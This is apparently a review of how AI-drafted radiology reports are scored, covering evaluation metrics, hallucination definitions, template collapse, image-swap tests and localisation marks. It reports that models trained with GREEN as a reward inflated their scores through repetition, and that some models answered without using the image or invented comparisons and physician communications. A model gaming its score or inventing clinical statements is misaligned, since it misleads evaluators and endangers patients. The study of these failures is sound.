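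A has two matched findings and one significant error, so it scores 0.67. That is a high score for a report that missed the only finding that needed treatment. *CRIMSON* (Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by ignoring normal findings and weighting abnormal ones by severity. On its scale, a candidate that calls an abnormal scan normal gets 0, and a perfect report gets 1.

| Score | A (denies the pneumothorax) | B (correct) |
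|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.86 | 0 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.89 | 0.32 |
| RadGraph F1 (entities only) | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| CheXbert F1 (abnormal findings) | 0 | 1 |
| RadFact precision and recall | 0.67 | 1 |
| GREEN | 0.67 | 1 |
| CRIMSON | 0 | 1 |

The last three rows assume that the judge makes no mistakes. In practice, judges often penalise harmless differences. Lu and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 flagged 98.5% of the reports with a significant error but accepted only 42.5% of the harmless variations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged slightly fewer of the errors, 91.5%, but accepted 84% of the harmless variations. Having the model list the differences before grading them raised GPT-5.1's acceptance of harmless variations to 69.5% but lowered Claude's to 51%. Both models now have successors. For safety, a judge that is too strict is better than one that is too lenient, but an overly strict judge can make a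 model with an unusual writing style look dangerous.

### Deciding which errors matter

Severity weights are meant to make a score reflect harm to patients. In *A Clinically-Informed Framework for Evaluating Vision-Language Models in Radiology Report Generation*, Guan, Hou and colleagues (2024) worked with physicians to define 12 types of error, each with a low, medium or high risk level. They used these to analyse reports by three models (DeepSeek VL2, CXR-LLaVA and CheXagent) on 685 chest X-ray cases with expert annotations, and built a risk-weighted error score called CREST. Risk levels are clearly better than treating all errors as equal, but a risk level for each type captures only part of the harm, because errors of the same type can be trivial or dangerous.

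CRIMSON attaches the weight to the finding and takes the patient's age into account. Calcium in the aorta has no weight at 75, when it is expected, but can count as a finding that needs action at 25. An urgent finding has a weight of 1, a non-urgent one that needs action 0.5, and one that needs no action but is worth recording 0.25. Someone still has to choose these weights, and they have odd consequences. Missing four findings like a cervical rib (a harmless extra rib) carries the same penalty as missing a tension pneumothorax, which can kill within minutes.

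*RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026) provides the best data on which errors radiologists consider significant. Its scoring method, also called RadMatch, uses a language model to extract the findings from the two reports being compared, match them and grade the differences. The main score is the number of significant errors. To test the method, the team took 100 reports on chest and abdominal CT scans and had Claude Opus 4.8 write three altered versions of each, inserting between zero and seven errors. For each of the 300 versions, two radiologists from a group of four compared the text with the original without knowing which errors had been inserted.

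The radiologists logged 1,582 errors and marked 29% as clinically significant, even though the team had planned every inserted error to be significant. Hallucinations, defined here as findings absent from the original report, made up 57% of the errors. The radiologists graded 71% of the hallucinations as insignificant, the same share as for all errors, so hallucinations were about as likely to be significant as the other errors. A hospital can't use these figures to predict what its own model will get wrong, because a language model inserted the errors according to a plan, and neither the mix of errors nor the share that was significant reflects a natural rate.

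The radiologists also disagreed about which errors were significant. Kendall's tau measures how often two sets of ratings put a pair of reports in the same order. It is 1 for perfect agreement and around 0 when the ratings are unrelated. Tau between radiologists was 0.69 for the total number of errors but only 0.40 for significant errors. This limits how well anyone can validate a score of significant errors, because the radiologists' ratings are the standard it is compared against.

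### How closely the scores follow radiologists

Corbière and colleagues compared RadMatch with other scores on their own CT reports and three sets of chest X-ray reports. The table gives Kendall's tau between each score and the radiologists' error counts.

| | ReXVal, all errors | RadPref, significant errors | RadEvalExpert, significant errors | CT reports, significant errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
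| Radiologists with one another | 0.81 | 0.77 | not reported | 0.40 |
| RadMatch | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| CRIMSON | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| RadFact | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| GREEN | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| BLEU | 0.35 | 0.30 | −0.03 | 0.01 |

The older scores do fairly well on ReXVal, but its candidates are real reports on other patients, so many differ grossly from the reference. RadEvalExpert, which accompanies *RadEval* (2025), a toolkit for computing these scores, is closer to what developers do because its candidates are reports by three models on the same scans. On RadEvalExpert, BLEU, ROUGE-L and RadGraph F1 were almost unrelated to the number of significant errors.

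RadMatch's developers reported its lead themselves, and part of that lead depends on the method of comparison. On RadEvalExpert, its advantage over CRIMSON shrinks from 0.27 to 0.10 when only reports on the same scan are compared. RadMatch's elaborate procedure may also be unnecessary for ranking reports, because a single prompt asking the same language model to count significant errors reached 0.56 on RadEvalExpert, slightly above RadMatch. But the procedure records every decision, so a radiologist can check them.

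### Template collapse

Candidate A is close to what a model would write if it gave every patient the same normal report. Some models nearly do this, which Parikh, Feragen and colleagues (2026) call template collapse in *Measuring What VLMs Don't Say*. They fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B, a general-purpose model, on chest X-ray reports and had it write reports for a test set of 2,000 studies. They varied only how the software picked each next word. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable word, while other settings draw at random from the probable ones.

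With greedy decoding, only 0.3% of the reports were unique, or about six different reports for 2,000 studies, compared with 82% of the radiologists' reports. Greedy decoding and a similar setting, beam search, used between 22 and 38 different words, about 5% of the radiologists' vocabulary. Yet greedy decoding scored 0.78 on BERTScore and 0.34 on ROUGE-1, which counts shared single words, while a setting that produced 100% unique reports scored 0.71 and 0.20. A developer who chose settings by these scores would choose greedy decoding despite its repetitive reports.

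Varied reports aren't necessarily accurate, so the random settings' lower scores may be justified. Those settings also introduced new associations between medical terms and the patient's sex. Parikh and colleagues say that clinicians still need to confirm whether the lost words are meaningful omissions. The collapse was milder in LLaVA-Rad, an existing radiology model, where 46% of reports were unique with greedy decoding.

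*Generating Reports or Repeating Templates?* (Maye-Lasserre, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence, from chest CT, that clinical content disappears. One model, CT-CHAT, gave the same normal report for 28.9% of test cases, while the radiologists' most repeated report accounted for 0.8%. Of the five systems compared, SAMF had the highest ROUGE-L (0.39) but the lowest macro-averaged F1 for findings (0.10), and its recall was zero for the rarest quarter of findings. The team's own system, which uses a separate classifier to detect findings before a language model writes the report, had a ROUGE-L of 0.30 and an F1 of 0.49. It raised more false alarms than CT-CHAT, with a precision of 0.41 against 0.49.

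This is probably because most findings are absent from any given scan, so most sentences in a reference report describe something normal. A model that learns to reproduce those sentences gets most of the words right without detecting anything.

A simple safeguard is to score a fixed normal report as if a model had written it, as Corbière and colleagues did with RadMatch. On the Boston chest X-rays, the fixed report had 2.53 significant errors per study, and the best model had 2.08. On CT, 38 of 41 model-dataset combinations did worse than the fixed report, because the models reported more false findings than real ones. Some of those "false" findings may be real ones that the radiologist omitted. But on two of the four CT datasets, at least 43% of each model's unsupported claims would have to be true or harmless for it to match the fixed report.

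Better scores can also become misleading if developers train models to maximise them. Corbière and colleagues cite an earlier project that used GREEN as a training reward and produced reports up to 2.5 times as long, mostly through repetition. Under GREEN's formula, repetition can raise the score. A report with two matched findings and one error scores 0.67. If it mentions each correct finding twice and the judge counts both mentions, it scores 0.80.

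### What a score can support

Language-model judges agree with radiologists much more closely than word-overlap scores do, and they can explain each error they count. In a test that Baharoon and colleagues built from 30 difficult comparisons, the judge CRIMSON agreed with three radiologists on all 30, the judge GREEN on 10, and the word-overlap score ROUGE-L on 2, although the same team designed both the test and CRIMSON. Judges are also fast enough to rerun after every software update, which no team of radiologists could match. RadMatch, for example, can score 300 CT reports in about 20 minutes on two consumer graphics cards inside a hospital.

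This makes a judge well suited to comparing versions of a model and catching updates that make it worse, provided the test set and the judge stay the same. On identical ReXVal reports, RadMatch counted 1.41 errors per report with one language model as judge and 1.62 with another, a gap that could be mistaken for a real difference between two drafting models. With a fixed judge, repeated runs varied so little that a change of more than about 0.06 errors per report is unlikely to be noise. As with radiologists' error rates, an average is not enough, so developers should also track recall for each dangerous finding.

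A good score cannot support a claim of clinical safety. Huang and colleagues point out that similarity scores don't show whether a report missed a critical lesion. Judges come closer to showing this, but they still make mistakes about the errors that matter most. When radiologists reviewed RadMatch's decisions on 60 studies, they agreed that 93.6% of the errors it counted were errors, but agreed with only 75 of the 100 it graded as significant. RadMatch missed three of the 88 errors that the radiologists considered significant and graded ten others as insignificant. The radiologists could see its decisions as they worked, so an independent reading might well have found more disagreement.

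Even an automated judge that ranked reports perfectly would show only which model is better, and the better model could still be too dangerous to use. A count of errors measured against the original report also inherits any mistakes in that report. Automated scores can help developers choose which models radiologists should test, but the error rates needed for the first premise have to come from radiologists and from better reference standards such as CT.

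## Hallucination: statements the inputs do not support

Here, a hallucination is report content that the model's inputs do not support. Some studies define the term more narrowly or broadly, and published rates range from 0.3% to 82.3%. Much of that range comes from what the investigators chose to count, though the models also differ.

### Three definitions

The narrowest definition of hallucination covers content that could not have come from the inputs, whatever the scan shows. The Seoul emergency study, *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation*, used this definition. Each model received a single frontal X-ray, so the readers marked any reference to a side view, the patient's history or an earlier scan as hallucination. MAIRA-2, for example, compared a patient's X-ray with an earlier one it had not been given. The readers also marked measurements,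 because the models had no information about scale. A false finding did not count if an X-ray could show it, so when MedVersa reported a pneumothorax that a 35-year-old man did not have, the investigators classed it as a false positive.

By this definition, the hallucination rate was 0.3% for AIRead, 5.4% for MedGemma, 11.0% for Lingshu, 12.3% for MedVersa and 17.4% for MAIRA-2. The rate for radiologists' reports was 0.1%, based on a single rating that the investigators thought was mistaken.

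Other studies count any finding that the patient does not have, which would include MedVersa's pneumothorax. A third approach is to count whatever is absent from a source text, usually the radiologist's original report, as the radiologists who tested the RadMatch score did. Under this definition, a real finding that the original radiologist left out counts as a hallucination, and a model can score better by copying the source. *Towards Responsible Multimodal Medical Reasoning via Context-Aligned Vision-Language Models* (Khan, Chhabriya and colleagues, 2026) counted "hallucinated keywords" in a model's output. The average fell from 1.14 per study with the image alone to 0.25 when the radiologist's report was also an input, but a model could achieve that drop by repeating the report.

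The definition of hallucination can greatly change the measured rate, even for one model on one set of scans. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Grounded Multi-View Reasoning for Clinically Reliable Radiology Report Generation*, tested their model, RG-MVR, on 22 examinations from a hospital in China. Two physicians found an unsupported statement about a device or procedure in seven reports (32%), an unsupported comparison with an earlier scan in nine (41%), and at least one incorrect or unsupported statement of any kind in 20 (91%). Any of these three figures could be reported as the hallucination rate. The sample is very small, and the team could not confirm that the physicians were blinded.

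### Why HalluCXR's rates are so high

*HalluCXR* (Wang and Li, 2026) reports the highest hallucination rates. Wang and Li gave six models 856 frontal chest X-rays from 220 patients, each with three different prompts, which produced 15,408 outputs. One prompt asked for all visible findings, one asked whether a named finding was present, and one asked for a differential diagnosis (a list of conditions that could explain the image).

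Five of the six models are general-purpose, and all five now have successors. The sixth, BiomedCLIP, matches the image to a fixed list of labels and does not generate text. None of the six had been fine-tuned to write radiology reports.

Software searched each output for 12 findings, allowing for negations such as "no evidence of", and compared the results with labels that other software had extracted from the radiologist's report. An output counted as hallucinated if it contained an unlabeled finding or left out a labeled one. A language-model judge then rated severity, with the top level reserved for errors that could lead to the wrong treatment or a missed finding.

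| Model | All prompts | List all findings | Yes or no | Differential diagnosis | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP | 61.9% | 79.1% | 27.6% | 79.1% | 36.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 67.1% | 81.7% | 20.9% | 98.8% | 74.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 71.1% | 86.9% | 29.8% | 96.5% | 46.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 71.2% | 95.7% | 20.8% | 97.2% | 43.0% |
| InternVL2 | 76.6% | 97.2% | 33.9% | 98.6% | 71.4% |
| Qwen2-VL | 82.3% | 83.2% | 65.0% | 98.8% | 80.2% |

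Several features of the method inflate these numbers. Omissions made up 30% of the errors counted, and most people would not call an omission a hallucination. A third of all outputs came from the differential diagnosis prompt. A differential diagnosis is supposed to include conditions the patient may not have, yet keyword matching seems to treat "could be pneumonia or oedema" as two reported findings.

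The labels can also cause a correct statement to be counted as a fabrication. The most common "fabrications" were lung opacity, pleural effusion and an enlarged heart. The Seoul radiologists usually left an enlarged heart out of their reports, and if the radiologists behind HalluCXR's labels had similar habits, some of the "fabrications" were real findings. The software could also count one fabrication and one omission if the radiologist wrote "consolidation" and the model called the same area an "opacity".

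Even the low hallucination rates are hard to interpret. The expected answer was yes for 79% of the yes-or-no questions, so LLaVA-NeXT had a hallucination rate of only 20.9% on them by defaulting to yes. Its balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) was 50%, the same as guessing.

Wang and Li checked the keyword software against 250 outputs that two coauthors had annotated, and agreement was high (F1 of 0.959). The two annotators had training in clinical informatics, but the paper does not describe them as radiologists. If they judged the outputs against the same labels and reports, the agreement with the software shows that it applies the definition consistently, but doesn't show that the patients lacked the findings.

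The severity figures are weaker. Of the 210 outputs assessed by both the annotators and the judge, the annotators considered 38 free of hallucinations, but the judge flagged 34 of those as hallucinated. That error rate makes the judge unreliable however many hallucination-free outputs there are, although Wang and Li attribute the poor agreement to their small number. They also report that severity ratings agreed "within ±1" in 97.1% of cases, but on a three-level scale, ratings differ by more than one level only when one rater picks the lowest and the other the highest. The severe rates of 36.4% to 80.2% may therefore be much too high.

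The results for X-rays with no positive labels are more informative, because a model cannot omit a finding that has no label. On these X-rays, the rate was still 89.1% for Gemini 3 Flash, 54.0% for GPT-5.1 and 7.6% for BiomedCLIP. The differential diagnosis prompt also inflates these figures, but only a third of the outputs came from it, so it cannot account for all of Gemini's rate.

### How models come to write unsupported statements

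Models learn to make comparisons with scans that don't exist from the reports they are trained on. Radiologists usually have the patient's earlier X-rays open, so their reports often use phrases such as "stable" and "again noted". If developers pair these reports with the current image alone, the model learns to write "unchanged" about images that resemble follow-up scans, even when the image is the patient's first X-ray.

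*Knowledge Matters* (2021), an early paper on report generation, reproduces cases in which an unsupported statement happened to match the reference report. In one, the radiologist wrote that there was no relevant change from the previous radiograph, and the model produced the identical sentence, which would get a perfect word-overlap score.

The Seoul results fit this explanation. MAIRA-2, which was built to use earlier scans, had the highest hallucination rate when it was given none. According to the study's supplement, MAIRA-2's rate was 21.0% in patients aged 65 or over and 13.0% in younger patients. Older patients are more likely to have had earlier scans, so MAIRA-2 may have learned to associate older-looking chests with comparison phrases.

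Word patterns can also outweigh the image. Suppose, with invented numbers, that four in five training reports that begin "Enlarged heart with" go on to mention fluid in the lungs. The text alone then gives odds of 4 to 1 in favour of fluid. If the image gives independent evidence of 2 to 1 against, the combined odds are still 2 to 1 in favour, and software that always picks the most likely continuation will report fluid. For one in three such patients, that finding would be false, and the image evidence had pointed against it. Because the software would be right for the other two, further training on similar reports would not remove this error.

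*Aligning Findings with Diagnosis* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes hallucination as a common result of standard fine-tuning and gives invented pleural effusions as an example. *Dismantling Pathological Shortcuts* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces hallucinated objects in general-purpose models to particular attention heads, components that control how much each part of the input affects the next word. At the steps that determined the error, these heads had stopped using the image and were following language patterns instead. Radiology models have similar components, but separate tests would be needed to show whether the same heads cause their hallucinations.

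A model can also use the image but rely on the wrong part of it, which is called a shortcut. The standard example is the chest drain, which doctors insert to treat a pneumothorax. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) cites an earlier study in which six image-text models performed better on chest X-rays with drains than on those without. A model that relies on drains may report a pneumothorax that has already resolved and, worse, will tend to miss an untreated one.

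### Swapping, hiding and removing the image

Investigators can test whether a model uses the image by changing only the image. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) did this with eight systems and 2,548 yes-or-no questions in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*. They covered parts of the X-ray, removed it, or replaced it with another patient's X-ray, random noise or a photograph of a cat.

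LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical model, answered yes to every question regardless of the image. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed 15.0% of its correct answers when the X-ray was swapped for one with the opposite label for the finding, and 13.6% when the new X-ray had the same label, so its changes had almost nothing to do with the finding. Gemma-4-26B, Qwen3-VL-32B and MedGemma-1.5-4B did respond to the finding, but they kept 46% to 52% of their correct answers after a swap to an opposite-label X-ray, which made those answers wrong.

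A model can examine both X-rays, misread the second and give the same answer twice, so that last result doesn't mean that these three models ignored the image half the time. The swap test is conclusive only for a model like LLaVA-Med-7B, whose answers never change.

Accuracy scores had hidden the problem because many questions could be answered correctly without the images. A language model that received only the text of the questions got 55.3% of them right, more than LLaVA-Med-7B (47.9%) or Mistral-Small-4-119B (46.6%). It scored 91.8% on 452 questions where the finding was always present, and always answering yes would have scored 100%. On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, while the systems scored between 50% and 73%.

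The models also differed in what they did without an X-ray. Gemma-4-26B declined to answer any question about a finding when it had no image, and it usually declined when given the cat image. Qwen3-VL-32B reproduced 64% of its correct answers with no image. When given the cat image, it answered no to every question about a finding, which in a report would amount to describing a normal chest X-ray.

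In *SHOVIR*, Ruffini, Salmé and colleagues (2026) tested report writing rather than yes-or-no answers. They took two collections of chest X-rays in which boxes mark the findings, and gave each box a disease label. They then covered selected regions and compared what eight models reported before and after.

The investigators looked for two kinds of failure. In a direct shortcut, the model still reports a finding after the investigators hide the evidence for it, such as an enlarged heart when the heart is covered. In a contextual shortcut, the model stops reporting a finding that is still visible once a neighbouring abnormality is hidden. For instance, it might stop reporting a pleural effusion when an enlarged heart is covered.

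The amount of shortcut behaviour varied substantially between models and between the two collections. The models that wrote the best reports on intact images were not necessarily the best at basing findings on the right region. A hospital therefore can't infer from a good report score that a model relies on the evidence in the scan.

Covering part of an image is an imperfect test, though. A large effusion can push the heart sideways, which leaves a clue outside the covered area, and an X-ray with a hidden patch is unlike the images the model was trained on. Contextual shortcuts aren't always faults either, since radiologists also interpret one finding in light of another.

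### Hard cases for the definitions

These invented examples show how the three definitions can disagree about the same statement.

| Draft content | Could not come from the inputs | Finding not present | Not in the original report |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Unchanged", with no earlier scan supplied, where the original report also has "unchanged" | Hallucination | Not counted | Not counted |
| A pneumothorax that the patient does not have | Not counted | Hallucination | Hallucination |
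| A real effusion that the original report leaves out | Not counted | Not counted | Hallucination |
| A correct normal report written without using the image | Not counted | Not counted | Not counted |
| Tuberculosis stated as fact from one X-ray, later confirmed by a laboratory | Hallucination | Not counted | Depends on the original report |

"Unchanged" may be true, since the patient's heart could be the same size as it was last year. But the model's inputs could not establish that, so the statement is still unsupported, and a definition of hallucination based only on truth would miss it.

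The correct normal report is not a hallucination under any of the definitions, and arguably should not be, because the image supports every sentence in it. The fault is in how the model produced the report. The model may give the next patient the same normal report even if that patient has a collapsed lung, as in the template collapse described earlier. Evaluators could detect this by swapping the images, but not by grading that one report.

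*AR-RRG* (2026) contains a less obvious case of the same problem. An intensive care patient had a breathing tube, a stomach tube and a catheter in a neck vein. A version of the system using only the image reported none of them. Another version inferred from similar stored cases that devices were present. It was right this time, but it might produce the same sentence for a similar patient without a breathing tube.

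In the tuberculosis example, support is a matter of degree. A cavity at the top of a lung supports "possible tuberculosis" but not "tuberculosis", although a line of clinical history could make the stronger wording reasonable. Human readers seem to find such cases difficult. In the Seoul supplement, agreement on hallucinations (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.78 for MAIRA-2, whose reports included comparisons with absent scans, but 0.19 for MedGemma, whose reports included inferred medical information that the image did not contain. Part of this gap arises because kappa tends to be low when readers flag few reports. A gap would also be expected if invented comparisons are easier to recognise than overconfident inferences.

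Across all the reports, readers agreed more on hallucinations (kappa 0.67) than on unacceptable, clinically significant misses (kappa 0.39). Different readers can therefore apply the narrow definition of hallucination and get similar answers.

### Training remedies

The most direct remedy for invented comparisons is to delete comparisons with earlier scans from the training reports, as was done for PaliGemma 2. The model then can't write a comparison even when an earlier scan exists, so the radiologist has to add it. To measure the benefit, developers would need to train one version of the model on the cleaned reports and another on the originals, then count the unsupported comparisons each version writes.

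A model that is given the earlier scan, as MAIRA-X is, can compare the two images, but it may not do so. If the previous report is also an input, the model can copy from it and repeat its mistakes. Developers could test whether the model uses the earlier scan by replacing it with another patient's and checking whether the comparison changes.

Fan and colleagues tested a different approach, RG-MVR, which retrieves reports on similar patients and reduces the influence of any that fit the current image poorly. It also predicts whether each finding is present separately from whether the report should mention it. In the 22 examinations from China, the number of reports with unsupported comparisons fell from 20 with the baseline model to 9 with RG-MVR, and the number with unsupported statements about devices or procedures fell from 15 to 7. However, the number with any incorrect or unsupported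 statement fell only from 22 to 20, a difference that could be due to chance.

RG-MVR also seems to have improved partly by reporting less. The published rates work out to 53 positive labels found by software in the baseline reports, four of which matched the radiologists' reports, and 24 in RG-MVR's reports, three of which matched. A model that reports almost nothing will rarely hallucinate, so a fall in hallucinations should always be presented with omission figures.

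Reinforcement training rewards a model for whole reports rather than for predicting each next word. Zhao and colleagues have the model write several candidate reports for each X-ray, each with a list of disease labels. Training then raises the probability of candidates that score above the group's average. The score depends on whether the report and labels are consistent with each other and with the radiologist's findings, how closely the report's meaning matches the original's, and whether the output has the required structure. They report significantly fewer hallucinations than with standard fine-tuning.

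Agreement between a report and its own labels is no protection by itself, because a model that invents an effusion in both is perfectly consistent. The size of the rewards matters too. A correct positive finding earns 2 points, a correct negative earns 1, and an error in either direction costs 0.3. If the probability that a finding is present is p, the average rewards are:

Reporting it: 2p − 0.3(1 − p)

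Denying it: (1 − p) − 0.3p

Reporting a finding scores higher than omitting it whenever p is above about 0.36, so on this part of the score the model does better by reporting some findings that are probably absent. This is a reasonable way to reduce omissions, but it encourages false findings.

Preference training is an alternative that needs less compute, in which the model learns from fixed pairs of better and worse reports. Zhao and colleagues consider it limited because the model can't try new outputs during training and have its errors corrected.

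Rewarding correct answers can even make a model rely less on the image. Cohere Labs' *When AI Doctors "See" What Isn't There* reports that reinforcement training on medical image questions raised accuracy but weakened the link between image and answer. One of its measures counts cases where the model's reasoning describes specific visual details, yet its answer stays the same when the investigators shuffle the images.

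Other developers try to train models to base their output on the image. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) describes a method that finds a similar-looking image with a different label and penalises the model if its answer does not change. *CogRad* (Khan, Maqsood and colleagues, 2026) adds a training penalty for statements that the image does not support. These methods address the cause more directly than a reward for accuracy does. A fair test would need image swaps and occlusions that were not used in training.

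### When a hallucination matters

Many hallucinations are harmless, as most of those in the RadMatch study were. For example, "heart size unchanged" makes little difference for a patient with a normal heart. But "nodule unchanged" could lead doctors to cancel a follow-up scan that would have found a cancer, because they worry less about a nodule that has not grown.

Hallucinations are also harder to catch when the scan does not show the mistake. A radiologist can check a false pneumothorax against the image, but has to look in the patient's record to discover that a comparison with an earlier scan was invented. Checking the record may take only seconds, but the radiologist has to think of doing it, and "unchanged" is so common in radiology reports that it may not prompt a check.

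The Seoul investigators found that MedVersa's report on the 26-year-old man with a large pneumothorax described the pneumothorax correctly but added a statement about communication with a physician, which the model had no basis for. A radiologist who compared the draft with the X-ray would have found the main finding right. If the radiologist had then signed the report, the made-up communication would have entered the record. Staff who read it could reasonably assume that someone was already dealing with the patient, when a doctor may need to act on a large pneumothorax at once.

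The narrow definition of hallucination is the most useful one for judging whether radiologists can notice a model's errors. Radiologists need the patient's record to catch some of these errors and the scan to catch others, so a hospital should ask for separate counts of invented comparisons, devices and communications, alongside the rate of false findings.

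## Localisation: what a marked region does and does not prove

A mark on the image shows a radiologist where to look, which speeds up checking a false finding against the scan. Marks therefore bear on the third premise, that a radiologist can notice the errors left in a draft. But a mark can look convincing next to a false sentence, and a finding that the model missed has no mark.

### Three kinds of mark

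Bannur and colleagues, who developed MAIRA-2, define a grounded report as a list of sentences that each describe at most one observation and have zero or more marks on the image. "No pneumothorax" gets no mark, and neither does a diffuse haze with no particular location. A mark should be as tight as possible while still containing the finding.

Three techniques produce marks, and a radiologist may not be able to tell from the screen which one a product uses.

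The first is a box that the model learns to output along with its text, by training on images where radiologists have drawn boxes. MAIRA-2 lays a 100-by-100 grid over the X-ray. After writing a sentence, it picks four coordinates for the top-left and bottom-right corners of the box, in the same way it picks words.

A heatmap, by contrast, is something that software computes after the model has answered. The best-known method is Grad-CAM. In its original form, the software takes the model's internal feature maps A₁, A₂ and so on, each of which holds one value per image location. It works out how strongly a small change in each map would raise the score of the answer, and uses the average as that map's weight w:

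heat at a location = max(0, w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + …)

The heatmap is bright where image features raised the score. Mall and colleagues adapted the method for Harrison.Rad 1.5, so questions about a pneumothorax and about rib fractures produce different heatmaps on the same X-ray.

The third option is to have a separate model mark the regions. A detection model does this without seeing the draft. *Generalised Medical Phrase Grounding* (Zhang, Chandra and Nicolson, 2025) introduced MedGrounder, which takes an X-ray and a sentence from any source. It proposes up to five boxes, each with a confidence score, and discards those that score below 0.8.

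### Measuring overlap

The usual measure of how well two boxes match is intersection over union (IoU), the area they share divided by the total area they cover. It is 0 if they do not overlap and 1 if they coincide. Suppose a radiologist and a model each draw a box of 100 by 100 pixels, but the model's is 50 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 50 × 100 = 5,000 pixels and together cover 10,000 + 10,000 − 5,000 = 15,000, so the IoU is 0.33.

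The cutoff for a good enough IoU is a convention. *VinDr-CXR-VQA* (2025), a set of questions about chest X-rays, treats 0.3 as "acceptable" and 0.5 as "good", so this box, at 0.33, would meet only the lower standard. IoU also penalises loose boxes heavily. A box of 200 by 200 pixels that surrounds the radiologist's box scores only 0.25, though anyone who searched inside it would find the abnormality.

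A mean IoU can leave out missed boxes. In *RadSight* (2026), which describes a model for several types of scan, the mean for images with more than one box includes only pairs of predicted and reference boxes that overlap by at least 0.3. If an image shows two effusions and the model marks one with an IoU of 0.8 and misses the other, the mean for that image is 0.8, but it would be 0.4 if the missed effusion counted as zero.

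### MAIRA-2 and RadFact

MAIRA-2's results date from 2024 and are no longer the best available, but they are still useful because the RadFact score separates errors in the sentence from errors in the box.

If the reference report supports a sentence, the sentence's box passes when at least half of its pixels lie inside the reference boxes for the same finding. The shifted box in the example above would just pass, with 5,000 of its 10,000 pixels inside. A tiny box anywhere inside the reference region would also pass, so RadFact makes the comparison in reverse too, to see how much of the reference region the model's boxes cover.

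| | GR-Bench (US hospitals) | PadChest-GR (Spanish-language reports) |
|---|---|---|
| All sentences that the reference supports | 74.1% | 56.0% |
| Supported sentences with a box that passes | 68.8% | 80.2% |
| All boxed sentences with both supported text and a box that passes | 33.5% | 37.1% |

Dividing the last row by the one above it shows that the reference report supported the text of about 49% of MAIRA-2's boxed sentences on GR-Bench and 46% on PadChest-GR. Some of the unsupported sentences may have described real findings that the radiologist left out. Even so, boxed sentences on GR-Bench did much worse than sentences overall, so a reader who took a box as a sign of reliability would have been misled. The gap is probably due to the many statements like "no pneumothorax" in the overall figure, which need no box and are usually true.

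A score for boxes can improve while the reports get worse. Bannur and colleagues trained a version of the model only on grounded reports, without the much larger set of ordinary ones. The share of sentences that were supported fell from 73.5% to 68.9%, but the share of supported sentences with a passing box rose from 68.2% to 74.3%. They suggest that this version got fewer findings right but placed a larger share of them correctly. The rise in the box score could be due to chance, but reporting only that score would have made the worse model look better.

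### Results from 2025 and 2026

Google's successor to the original small MedGemma model draws boxes on chest X-rays much more accurately. According to the *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), mean IoU rose from 0.03 to 0.38, close to the 0.39 of the general-purpose Gemini 3 Pro. The developers had added about 40,000 X-rays with boxes to the training data.

However, those boxes mark anatomical regions, such as the lower part of the left lung, not findings. The result shows that the new version can outline a lung zone, but a hospital would also want to know whether it can outline a nodule within that zone.

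In *ReXVQA* (2025), a set of chest X-ray questions, an earlier version of MedGemma correctly answered 83% of those about location and distribution. A model can apparently describe where something is and still be unable to draw a box around it, so the low scores above also do not show that MedGemma lacks information about location.

PadChest-GR gives a more direct test because radiologists drew its boxes around findings. Zhang and colleagues gave MAIRA-2 and MedGrounder the sentences from the reference reports, so the models only had to place the boxes. A sentence counted as correct if the model drew the right number of boxes and each had an IoU of at least 0.5.

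| Sentences in the test set | MAIRA-2 | MedGrounder |
|---|---|---|
| No box needed (874) | 91.0% | 89.7% |
| One box needed (983) | 45.8% | 47.6% |
| Several boxes needed (255) | 14.9% | 24.5% |
| All (2,112) | 60.7% | 62.2% |

Sentences that needed no box raise the overall figures considerably, because their wording alone often shows that no box is needed. For the 1,238 sentences that did need one, the rates work out to about 39% for MAIRA-2 and 43% for MedGrounder. Under a more lenient measure, which requires only that the centre of each box fall in the right region, the models scored 75% and 80% across all sentences. So they often find roughly the right place but draw the box differently from the radiologist.

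The results also vary greatly by finding. On another dataset, MS-CXR, MedGrounder placed every box for an enlarged heart correctly, compared with 50% for pleural effusion, 39% for pneumothorax and 17% for lung opacity. Zhang and colleagues found that it did best on findings that fill a standard anatomical region. The test set had only 176 phrases, so the figures for individual findings are rough. The order is still a safety concern, because the model was much less accurate on pneumothorax, which is easy to overlook when small, than on the heart, which a radiologist needs little help finding.

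Some apparent errors come from differences in how annotators drew the reference boxes. Adding PadChest-GR to MedGrounder's training data lowered the model's score for pleural effusion on MS-CXR from 50% to 14%. Effusion boxes are in systematically different places in the two datasets, so the model had learned one convention and scored poorly under the other. A low IoU can therefore mean that the box is in the wrong lung or that it follows another hospital's convention, and the only way to know which is to look at the image.

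Better boxes also can't correct a false sentence in a report. When Zhang and colleagues had MAIRA-2 write the text and MedGrounder add the boxes, the combined score for correct text and placement was 28.2%, compared with 27.9% when MAIRA-2 did both. They concluded that text quality was the main obstacle.

### From the box to the truth of the sentence

There are four combinations to consider, and a box helps the radiologist in some of them much more than in others.

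**The finding is real and the box is right.** Even in this best case, how much the box proves depends on the finding. A box around the heart would be in the right place whether or not the heart was enlarged, so the radiologist still has to judge the heart's size. A tight box around a two-centimetre nodule is better evidence, because a model would be unlikely to place one there by chance.

**A correct finding can come with a misplaced heatmap.** Mall and colleagues tested Harrison.Rad 1.5 on X-rays of fractures. The model answered correctly in 90.2% of cases, but the highlighted region fell on the fracture in only 78.7%. So in at least 11.5% of cases, the model answered correctly but highlighted the wrong place. A radiologist who checks only the highlighted bone and sees no fracture may delete a true finding from the draft.

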